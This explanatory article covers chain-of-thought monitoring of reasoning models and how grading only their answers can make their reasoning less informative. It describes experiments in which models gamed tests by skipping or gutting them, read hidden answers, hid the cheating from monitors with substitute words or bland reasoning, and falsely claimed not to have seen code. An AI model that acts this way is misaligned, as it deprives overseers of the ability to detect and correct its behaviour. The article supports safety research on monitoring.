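# Safety training on AI answers and its cost to readable reasoning

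## Why developers read a model's reasoning and try not to grade it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Its main purpose is to improve the answer, but people can also read it. Developers can often tell from the reasoning whether a model solved a programming task or only made it look solved. No staff could read millions of traces, so developers usually have a second model, called a monitor, read them.

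The same developers train their models to give harmless, honest and well-written answers. Several of them try to keep this training from affecting the reasoning by grading only the answer. The reasoning can still change, and it may then be less useful for monitoring. Developers and researchers disagree about how large this loss is and what to do about it, and much of the disagreement is about how the training works.

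### Making a reasoning model

Developers make a reasoning model in three broad stages. First, in pretraining, a neural network processes a huge body of text and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Then, in supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example responses and train the model to reproduce them. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

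Companies rarely publish the details of their training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls it the clearest documentation of this kind of training recipe and notes that Alibaba and Xiaomi have used similar ones.

DeepSeek began with an experiment, R1-Zero, that skipped the supervised stage and applied reinforcement learning straight to a pretrained model. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 responses, each consisting of reasoning followed by an answer. A program rewarded a response for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the required markers. The algorithm then compared each response with the rest of its group by computing a quantity called the advantage:

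advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong responses less likely, while keeping each update small.

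Each response gets a single advantage, which applies to both the reasoning and the answer. An idle remark in the reasoning therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many thousands of responses, the effects on idle remarks tend to cancel out, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever regularly precedes correct answers.

DeepSeek did not constrain the content of R1-Zero's reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so rewarding only results does not guarantee readable reasoning.

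DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which graded the reasoning directly. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

DeepSeek trained the model for helpfulness and harmlessness near the end. After another round of supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek ran a further phase of reinforcement learning in which reward models (networks trained to imitate a judge's scores) graded responses to general requests. One reward model was trained to pick the more helpful of two responses, using 66,000 pairs ranked by another DeepSeek model. Another was trained on 106,000 labelled examples to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the phase's 1,700 steps,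 because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary written for the user, while the safety reward model scored the reasoning and the summary together, since harmful content could appear in either. Like the helpfulness model, output-level safety training grades only the output. It rewards or penalises the final answer or visible action for its harmlessness, honesty or style.

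*An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes how developers do such grading today. Usually another AI checks the model's actions against a preference model or a written "spec" or "constitution", and its verdict determines the reward. The spec or constitution can cover honesty and tone as well as dangerous requests. Pachocki calls the method very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that the training did not cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the sources of that model's better alignment, so developers have good reason to keep grading this way.

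### What a monitor can tell from the reasoning

When people cannot easily supervise a system's decisions, they need another way to learn how it reaches them, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents reading its reasoning as a promising one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues give a reason to expect that reasoning to be informative. Models are pretrained on human text, so reasoning that helps a model reach a good answer is likely to be in human language and on the subject. The reasoning also affects what the model writes next. Once a model has written that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, it becomes more likely to write code that skips the tests than a genuine fix.

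Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it is allowed to read. Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, a model might write that it is going to skip the tests without describing the internal computation that led it to take that shortcut. That is a large omission, but a monitor can still catch the cheating from what the model wrote.

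Baker and colleagues argue that developers should care about monitorability because people can label what a model did, but nobody knows how to establish its true reasoning process. They add that only outputs affect the world, so a bad thought matters only if it eventually changes an output. They still count unfaithful reasoning, in a narrower sense, as one way monitoring can fail. Let *v* be a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats, and let *z* be the reasoning. The reasoning is faithful with respect to *v* if it contains all the information relevant to predicting *v*. A monitor can fail because *z* lacks that information or because the monitor cannot read it, as when an English-only monitor receives reasoning in French. If a better monitor succeeds, the information was there, but if every monitor fails, nobody can be sure whether it was missing or unreadable.

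To measure monitorability, researchers need cases in which they already know the right verdict. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, constructs several kinds. In one, the model receives an impossible coding task. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted them, and the researchers check whether a monitor finds any sign of this. In another, they add something to the prompt, such as a warning that a model with advanced cybersecurity knowledge will not be deployed. They measure whether this changes the model's answers, then check whether a monitor can find its influence in the reasoning.

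Their score is g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose 100 transcripts contain cheating and 100 do not. A monitor flags 80 of the cheating transcripts and passes 90 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags every transcript catches all the cheating but passes none of the clean ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

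Guan and colleagues prefer g-mean² to F1, a common score that combines recall (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) with precision (the share of flags that are correct). F1 depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of the transcripts that contain cheating and passes 99% of those that don't. If half the transcripts contain cheating, its F1 is 0.99. If one in a hundred does, half of its flags are false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.66, although it still classifies 99% of each group correctly. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Safety training changes how often a model misbehaves, so with a score like F1, that change could be mistaken for a change in how readable the reasoning is. Monitors in practice often raise few false alarms, so g-mean² mostly tracks the share of cases they catch. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and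 the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

### What happened when OpenAI graded the reasoning

Later arguments usually start from an experiment by Baker and colleagues. The first part took place during a real training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, from the same family as its early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. The model worked as an agent on software projects, alternating between reasoning and actions such as viewing and editing files, and was rewarded for making all of a project's tests pass. During training it found two tricks that worked in nearly every project: ending the program before all the tests had run, or raising an exception that made the testing software skip them.

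The researchers prompted GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for cheating. They compared a version of this monitor that read only the agent's actions and final outputs with one that also read its reasoning. Both tricks left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could later identify the attempts that used them with a simple text search.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks together | Precision |
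|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of cases the monitor missed from 40% to 5%. The small fall in precision is hard to interpret because the monitor was looking for any misbehaviour, while the text search recognised only the two tricks. A correct flag for some other form of cheating therefore counted as an error. The high recall applies only to two crude and very common exploits. The monitor also flagged rarer ones, such as code that read the expected values out of the test files, but the researchers had no complete list of these to check it against. Guan and colleagues later also found, over a much broader set of tests, that a monitor that saw only the reasoning did considerably better than one that saw only actions and answers.

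If a monitor can spot cheating this well, a developer might reasonably want to include its verdict in the reward. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent in the same kind of coding task. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The monitor read only the agent's reasoning. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more, and wrote openly that it was doing so. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case.

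The researchers then trained another agent that had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This agent cheated less than the first and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. By the g-mean² measure, such a monitor scores close to zero even if it never raises a false alarm. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), compares examples from the two agents. The first agent writes that it will define a function to skip all the tests, and does. The second writes at length about where a counter in the program might be going wrong, then replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing. Researchers call this obfuscated reasoning, in which the behaviour continues but the text omits or misdescribes it.

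This result has limits. A monitor that had access to the actions would have had a good chance of detecting the gutted test. The cheating was also simple enough to do without written planning, and Baker and colleagues concede that more complicated exploits may be harder to keep out of the reasoning. The timing is more troubling, because the penalty was a clear improvement early in training, with more genuine solutions and no more cheating than before, and the concealment came later. The researchers could see the change only because they had built tasks that let them detect cheating independently. A developer without such a check would have seen the monitor's flags disappear and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The researchers recommend that developers leave the reasoning alone and accept slightly weaker or more expensive models as a result, which they call a monitorability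 tax.

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues tested a much cruder penalty on small models. They penalised particular words that the models needed in their reasoning to solve a task. The models replaced the words with substitutes and went on solving the task by the same method. When the forbidden words belonged to a larger class, a model also learned to replace members of the class that had not appeared in training. The penalty relied on a string search, which is easier to get around than a monitor that can interpret the text. Still, unlike the agent in the OpenAI experiment, which left its plan out of the text, these models kept the information in the text and depended on it, but in a form that the search could no longer find.

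### The rule against grading reasoning

These experiments support a policy of grading outcomes and leaving the reasoning alone. OpenAI had announced a version of this policy before either study appeared. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 models that September, explains that the company might one day want to search the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating a user. This would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the reasoning.

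The same announcement said that users would see a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. This affects training indirectly. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a user asks for help making a dangerous chemical, and the model may write down harmful details while working out that it should refuse. A company that shows users this reasoning has to make it fit for them to read, and the obvious way is to train the model to keep its reasoning within the usage policy. If the company hides the reasoning and has a separate model write the summary, it no longer needs to do that training for this purpose.

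Pachocki wrote in 2026 that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, the first of these models to reach the public, mainly to protect that reasoning from supervision pressure in the long term. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the text. The 2024 announcement listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, without ranking them. Outsiders cannot check Pachocki's ranking, but OpenAI was already making the argument about supervision in 2024.

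According to Pachocki, the rule works because training that rewards only the outcomes of reasoning gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in the reasoning itself. He does not expect the rule to reveal every bad tendency. A model may never write down a tendency it can act on without reasoning, so the rule preserves developers' view of the abilities that depend on the written text.

Other developers took up the idea, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations signed a joint paper on preserving readable reasoning, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). But DeepSeek openly graded R1's reasoning for language and safety, and Anthropic graded some of its models' reasoning by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research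 group Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in a far smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. Redwood Research points out that a developer can easily test for such faults by altering only the reasoning in a recorded response and checking whether the reward changes.

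A developer can also follow the rule and still shape the reasoning. The rule does not cover supervised examples, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them. Baker and colleagues warn that the supervised stage could introduce less monitorable reasoning, which reinforcement learning might then strengthen. They also find a weaker pressure in their own work. OpenAI fixed bugs in training tasks when the monitor exposed them, but tricks that the monitor missed kept earning rewards. This could slowly favour cheating that does not show in the reasoning, although the researchers had not seen this happen. Reasoning has also become harder to separate from output, because recent models mix it with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Pachocki writes that developers have to supervise many of these interactions.

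A rule against grading reasoning has to permit grading answers, because no company can sell a model without training its answers to follow the usage policy. Even perfect compliance could therefore leave the reasoning exposed to training pressure, since the same weights produce both. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that pressure on the answers could also affect the reasoning, an effect now known as spillover. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that developers might optimise the reasoning indirectly even when they apply no direct pressure to it. The advantage formula adds to this concern because a grade based only on the answer still adjusts every token of the reasoning before it. DeepSeek scored only R1's final summary for helpfulness in the hope of "minimizing interference" with the reasoning, rather than preventing it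 entirely.

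## How grading only the answer changes the reasoning

In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a penalty that applied only to its answers. The penalised content became rarer in the reasoning too. They named this effect feedback spillover and proposed two mechanisms, both of which follow from the basic way reinforcement learning updates a model's weights.

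### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

A reasoning model writes its reasoning, *z*, and then an answer, *y*, that depends on it. Leaving the user's prompt out of the notation, the probability of the whole response is

p(z, y) = p(z) × p(y | z)

REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability. This gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more likely. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the gradient has one part for the reasoning and one for the answer:

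update = reward × (reasoning gradient + answer gradient)

Now suppose the reward consists of a task reward for solving the problem and an output penalty, zero or negative, for something in the answer. In the discussion of the July 2025 post, one of the researchers wrote the update for this case:

update = (task reward + output penalty) × (reasoning gradient + answer gradient)

The same holds for DeepSeek's method, with the advantage in place of the raw reward.

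Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, two of which contain the penalty. One of these is output penalty × reasoning gradient. Through this term, penalising an answer makes the reasoning before it less likely, even though the grader never reads that reasoning. Over many responses, training therefore favours reasoning that tends to come before well-graded answers, an effect called conditional spillover.

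The other, output penalty × answer gradient, concerns only the answer's tokens. But the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a weight change that keeps a topic out of the answers may keep it out of the reasoning too, an effect called parametric spillover. Tomek Korbak described a simple case in a comment on Marks and colleagues' post. The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every possible token. If training lowers the weights for one word in that layer, the word becomes less likely everywhere. He added that this shortcut would not work for more complicated kinds of concealment.

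Parametric spillover could happen even if the answer did not depend on the reasoning, while conditional spillover could happen even if separate networks wrote the two. They look the same from the outside, and one of the researchers regretted the terms because they sound like two effects rather than two explanations of one effect. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Using two models addresses only the parametric route, and deleting the term that multiplies the penalty by the reasoning gradient addresses only the conditional one. In the July experiments, using two models did not fully prevent the suppression, which the researchers took as some evidence that the conditional route also contributed.

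### A worked example

Conditional spillover happens only when the reasoning is linked to the grade. If every kind of reasoning led to equally good answers on average, training's pushes towards and away from each kind would cancel out.

Suppose a model reasons candidly about a task 80% of the time and blandly 20% of the time. A grader reads only the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Candid reasoning leads to an acceptable answer 50% of the time, and bland reasoning does so 90% of the time.

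The logit *s* sets the probability *p* of bland reasoning, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), so raising *s* makes bland reasoning more likely. At p = 0.2, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to *s* is 1 − p = 0.8 when the reasoning is bland and −p = −0.2 when it is candid. Each outcome contributes its probability times its reward times its gradient.

| Reasoning | Answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient | Contribution |
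|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | Acceptable | 0.18 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.144 |
| Bland | Unacceptable | 0.02 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Candid | Acceptable | 0.40 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.080 |
| Candid | Unacceptable | 0.40 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.064, which is also the product of the two probabilities and the difference in success rates: 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.064. The sum is positive, so training makes bland reasoning more likely even though nobody graded the reasoning. Candid reasoning still produces most of the acceptable answers, 40 in every 100 responses against 18 for bland reasoning, but the direction of the change depends on how often each kind of reasoning succeeds when the model uses it.

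If each update recalculated this gradient and moved *s* by exactly that amount, bland reasoning would be in the majority after 17 updates and reach 90% after about 50. The share of acceptable answers would meanwhile rise from 58% to 86%, so a developer who looked only at the answers would see steady progress.

The example keeps the two success rates fixed, but real training also improves the answers. If the model learned to give an acceptable answer after candid reasoning 80% of the time, the gradient at the starting point would fall to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. At 90%, it would be zero. How much candour the model loses therefore depends partly on whether it learns to write good answers after candid reasoning faster than it learns to stop reasoning candidly.

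Grading only the answer can also reinforce open planning, when such planning makes a correct answer more likely. *Chain of thought* that helps with the task should then become more common. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports gains in monitorability from training on problems with checkable answers. The gains depended strongly on the mix of training data, and allowing longer text in training could reduce them even as performance improved. OpenAI also found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of its 2025 frontier models. Grading answers therefore does not always harm readable reasoning, and experiments are needed to show which grades do.

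### The experiments of 2025

The July experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, and puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. In most experiments, the researchers added one of two penalties. One deducted a fixed amount each time a forbidden word appeared in the answer, up to a maximum. For the other, the model GPT-4.1 mini graded the answer according to written instructions.

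In the simplest task, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would too. It then gave an answer with a brief explanation. When the researchers penalised the word "detector" in this output, the word became rarer in the reasoning and in some cases disappeared. Using the word is not misbehaviour, so this is evidence of spillover but not of concealment.

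In another task, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones. It could run commands on a computer that held one file, a program for checking its answer. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so the correct answer failed the check. The model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer or by changing the program.

The stored answer was in a variable called GROUND_TRUTH. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, and the model solved as many puzzles as before. The model usually called the stored value the "answer" instead. A string search would miss this, but a monitor that can interpret text might catch it.

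The experiment with the model as judge is harder to dismiss. The judge saw only the short explanation accompanying each command, not the command itself, and penalised any mention of reading the checking program. Early in training, the reasoning mentioned the program's code and the answer in it. Later, the model went back to working on the grid without mentioning the program. In most attempts, the model also stated in its visible explanation that it could not see the code, in the same turn that it read it. The researchers never saw this in models trained without the penalty.

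Models trained with the penalty solved 82.6% of the puzzles, against 93.8% without it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out in a comment that the judge's score for the reasoning had fallen only from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the success rate had dropped by 11 percentage points. He suggested that rewards for concealment might not be competitive, or that the penalty had actually reduced some of the bad behaviour. Luke Marks replied that he had since trained one model four times as long, for 40,000 episodes. Its score fell to 0.05 and its success rate was 87%, so the weak effect in the original runs was at least partly due to short training.

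*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks, Woodworth and colleagues, November 2025) compared models trained only for the task with models that also received a penalty based on their outputs. The researchers tested three settings and averaged each result over ten runs. To measure whether the output penalty also affected the reasoning, they applied the penalty's test to the reasoning but never used that result in training.

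The first setting was a version of the terminal task with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The stored answer was random, so reading it was the only reliable way to succeed. The researchers penalised either the word "verifier", the prompt's term for the checking program, or anything a language model judged to be about reading that program's code. Under either penalty, the model kept submitting the correct answer nearly every time, but the test found fewer mentions of the cheating in its reasoning.

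In the setting with hints, Qwen3-4B received each question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. The researchers chose the "correct" answer at random and put it in the hint, so a model that did well must have used the hint. A language model judged whether the output mentioned the hint. Under the penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint much less often in its reasoning but still took the answer from it, which is clear evidence of obfuscated reasoning.

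In the remaining setting, a math task, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8, and a penalty applied if the output contained the derivative in fully expanded form. For example, one way to factor the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2)³ is to expand it to 5x⁴ + 16x³ + 3x² − 20x − 4 and then look for factors. Another is to apply the product rule and collect common factors, which gives (x − 1)(x + 2)²(5x + 1) without writing the expanded form. The prompt contained examples of the product rule, but the model did not use it before training. With the penalty, the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning.

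A reader objected that this last result shows no hidden misbehaviour. The researchers were looking for reasoning that wrote out the expanded derivative. If the reasoning no longer contains it, the behaviour has stopped and a monitor has nothing to miss. In the hint setting, by contrast, the model still used the hint.

The researchers agreed, and revised the paper to describe the polynomial case as one in which an output penalty greatly changed the kind of reasoning, rather than as an example of obfuscation. The original description would hold if any factoring of the derivative counted as the bad behaviour, but they considered this odd, since they were training the model to factor. The case still matters for spillover because a rule about the answer changed how the model wrote out its solution. But only two of the three settings now support the claim about concealment.

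### How far the results reach

Shah also objected to the design of the July experiments. The cheat was easy and needed little or no reasoning. Each model trained on a single task, so it could learn habits specific to that task. The researchers had sabotaged the puzzle so that only cheating earned the task reward, and they had removed the command from what the judge read. He thought this came very close to grading the model's process without looking at its reasoning.

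The sabotage created a conflict that ordinary safety training often avoids. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can earn a full reward by refusing, with nothing to hide. In these experiments, the model earned the most by cheating and not admitting it. Developers could reward that combination by accident if a faulty test rewards cheating while a separate grader penalizes answers that admit to it.

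The conflict explains why the answers became misleading, but not why the reasoning did. A model could have earned the full reward by writing in its reasoning that it was reading the file and leaving this out of the answer, but the models mostly moved away from doing so during training.

Model size may also explain the spillover. One commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish more strongly between reasoning and answer, and suspected that a model as small as Qwen3-4B treats both as a single response. Korbak likewise expected the effect to shrink as models get larger and receive more training in reasoning. The commenter proposed testing the explanation by telling the model in the prompt that it may be penalised for admitting something in the answer but not in the reasoning. A weaker effect with this prompt would support the explanation.

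The Qwen models' earlier training may also have affected the results of the spillover experiments. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* (2025), a review of what developers of downloadable models have disclosed, notes that Alibaba did not specify whether its final round of preference training for Qwen3 graded only the outputs. The reviewers assume that it graded the reasoning too. If so, the models had already learned to make their reasoning presentable before the experiments began, which could have made them easier to train further in that direction.

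Spillover was easy to produce. Marks said that the two penalties on words were the first ones the group tried, though they went through a few prompts for the judge before its penalty behaved reasonably. Drori and colleagues report that they did not have to adjust their tasks or penalties to get spillover. Whenever the output score fell and the task reward rose, the score on the reasoning fell too. The researchers conclude that developers should not assume that grading only outputs will keep reasoning monitorable. The evidence supports that warning well, but it gives no estimate of the effect in a model hundreds of times larger whose developer trains it on thousands of different tasks.

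The models also concealed their reasoning only in limited ways. They left out steps they did not need to write down, or described a method they had not used, but they did not invent a code. Drori and colleagues therefore see no contradiction with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning that a task requires. By contrast, when Skaf and colleagues penalised words directly in the reasoning, their models switched to substitutes and relied on those instead. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says it is unclear whether pressure on outputs alone could lead to encoded reasoning. One of the spillover researchers expected an example of this to be fairly hard to produce.

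### When the reward differs from the instructions

Reasoning can also become uninformative even when training does not penalize what the answer discloses. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied rewards that encourage something other than what the prompt asks for. They trained three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks, using a correct reward for one copy of each model and a faulty reward for another. Both copies received the same prompts, and both rewards depended only on the output.

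In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally, and the faulty reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but failed at least one.

The models learned the faulty goals, following them in at least 93% of responses on the length and comparison tasks and in 59% to 67% on coding. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these responses on average. When the monitor had to identify from the reasoning which reward a model was trained on, its average g-mean² was 0.17, below the 0.25 of a coin toss, because it so rarely flagged a response. On the length task, the models could reason about how to stay within the limit and then write answers three times over it. On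 coding, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase like "Output code".

The update formula allows for this, because the product of reward and answer gradient can teach a model to write longer answers whatever its reasoning contains, and nothing requires the reasoning to change too. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about what is in its prompt. To support this, they had another model infer a description of the faulty reward, put the description into half of the training prompts, and trained new models to write the resulting reasoning without it. The monitor then caught 85% of the cases.

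They also gave the trained models' reasoning to an untrained model, which then wrote the answers. On the length task, reasoning that only listed many topics to cover led to overlong answers about as often as reasoning that stated the real goal. Such a list, like the bland reasoning in the worked example, helps to earn the reward without revealing much about it.

Yan and Hewitt's models were larger than those in the 2025 experiments, so small size alone cannot explain why reasoning becomes uninformative under output rewards. Their result also makes it harder to tell whether a penalty on candid answers during safety training has made a company's model less monitorable, because faulty rewards elsewhere in the training could have the same effect. To find out, a developer needs to compare the model with one trained on the same tasks without the penalty. Drori and colleagues had such a comparison,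 and in their terminal and hint tasks the models trained without a penalty mentioned the cheating more often. Their results may differ from Yan and Hewitt's because Yan and Hewitt's models could follow the faulty reward without finding or reading anything, whereas the terminal task required the model to open a file.

### Less direct routes

The penalties in these experiments targeted one word or one admission. Commercial training more often uses a preference model, which scores how good an answer looks overall. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this could also put pressure on the reasoning if the reasoning and the answer share some weights, as they commonly do. This would be another case of parametric spillover. According to *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, developers of open models commonly do preference training after reasoning training. Any effect on the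 reasoning would then come late, with little further training to reverse it.

Human raters can also cause answer-only grading to affect the reasoning. If a company shows raters both the reasoning and the answer but asks them to rate only the answer, a rater who has just read an alarming remark in the reasoning may give the answer a lower rating. The company then trains a reward model on these ratings, using only the answers as input. The reward model can learn to give lower scores to answers with features that tend to accompany unpleasant reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the raters' reactions to the reasoning can therefore influence training that is meant to ignore it. The effect is probably weak when the answer gives little sign of what the reasoning contained.

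Repairing faulty training tasks can also select for silent cheating, as Baker and colleagues warned. Korbak and colleagues call this an evolutionary pressure across training runs. Suppose a collection of tasks has ten exploitable faults, and the model writes openly about exploiting eight of them. The monitor finds those eight and the developer fixes them. The next model can cheat only through the two faults that models exploit without comment, even though no training update has punished candid reasoning. Fixing the tasks is still worthwhile because it removes eight ways to cheat.

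Supervised training can have a similar effect. Developers often let a model write many responses, keep the good ones and train on those. In the worked example, 100 responses would include 40 acceptable answers after candid reasoning and 18 after bland reasoning. If the developer keeps all 58, the share of bland reasoning in the training data rises from 20% to 31% (18 ÷ 58). If the model learns to reproduce this mix and the developer repeats the procedure, the share rises to about 45%. Choosing responses by their answers alone therefore also selects for bland reasoning, even without reinforcement learning. The review of open models raises a related concern about filters that judge both answers and reasoning. If the test of a good action is faulty, a filter that also rejects bad-looking reasoning could keep examples in which the model cheats without mentioning it.

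### Harmlessness, honesty and style

Companies grade answers for several qualities, and grading for each may affect the reasoning differently. No published experiment appears to compare training for harmlessness, honesty and style on the same model and tasks, so the comparison here is an inference from the update formula and separate evidence. The pressure on the reasoning should be strongest when the grader penalises answers for content that candid reasoning would also contain.

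Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often does not meet this condition. Candid reasoning would note that the request is dangerous and that the model should refuse, which makes a refusal more likely. Candid reasoning then has the higher success rate, so training reinforces it. A parametric effect is still possible, since a model that learns to keep dangerous details out of its answers may also keep them out of its reasoning.

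This effect appears to be incomplete. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case where Qwen3-8B, a model with safety training, outlines ways to get around drug detection in its reasoning and then refuses to help. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls this pattern a leak and uses "escape" for the opposite, harmless-looking reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. A company that shows its model's reasoning to users has to worry about leaks. Escapes are the greater problem for a monitor that looks for bad behaviour, and losing some dangerous details from the reasoning before a refusal does little to weaken the monitor. These examples come from finished models, so they cannot show how much of this kind of reasoning the training had already removed.

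Other studies of safer reasoning do not measure spillover. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored markedly lower on safety when they judged its reasoning and answer together than when they judged the answer alone. They then used reinforcement learning to suppress unsafe exploration in the reasoning. But they computed the reward from the whole response, so the improvement came at least partly from direct pressure on the reasoning.

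Harmlessness training is riskier when a model acts on a computer and the grader relies on the model's account of what it did. If the grader penalises the model for reporting that it opened a forbidden file, but has no record of whether it did, the situation resembles the terminal experiment. Candid reasoning makes an honest report more likely, and an honest report lowers the reward. A grader that can check the model's actions avoids much of this problem, because the model can't escape the penalty by staying silent.

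Honesty training could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task, and a grader with access to the full record rewards it for admitting this in its final report. The model is more likely to admit the cheating if it has written about it in its reasoning. If acceptable reports follow candid reasoning with probability 0.9 and bland reasoning with probability 0.5, the gradient on bland reasoning becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.064. The pressure is as strong as before but now favours candid reasoning. The parametric route might also help, if learning to disclose things in answers makes a model disclose more in its reasoning.

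This depends on the grader being able to tell whether a report is true. A grader that can judge only whether a report sounds honest may score a confident report with no admissions higher, and the model is more likely to write one after reasoning that never mentions the cheating. The terminal experiment was nearly the reverse of honesty training, because the judge penalised true statements about reading the code and the model learned to make false ones. Drori and colleagues did not test whether rewarding true statements would have made the reasoning more open.

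Most style rules probably make reasoning only slightly harder to monitor. A model trained to answer politely or in short paragraphs may also reason that way, but a monitor could still identify what it was doing. The experiment with the word "detector" in effect tested a style rule. It greatly changed the vocabulary of the reasoning without hiding any misbehaviour, so the amount of spillover is a poor measure of how much harder monitoring becomes.

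Some style rules discourage statements that candid reasoning would include. A company may want answers that express little doubt, do not mention hidden instructions or do not explain where a guess came from. The hint experiment penalised an answer for mentioning its source, which a developer could easily see as a matter of style, and it produced some of the clearest concealment of 2025. A preference model that scores tone and honesty together may contain such a rule without anyone writing it. If reports that admit a failure score lower because they sound less helpful, this can cancel the benefit of rewarding the admission.

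## The case for training answers fully and accepting some loss

One response to spillover is to keep training answers as thoroughly as before and accept that the reasoning may become less readable. People who favour this do not want to grade the reasoning itself. They think the loss from grading answers is worth accepting because a model harms people through what it says and does. Its reasoning matters as evidence about that behaviour, and this evidence is needed less when the model behaves well.

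### Alignment as the main lever

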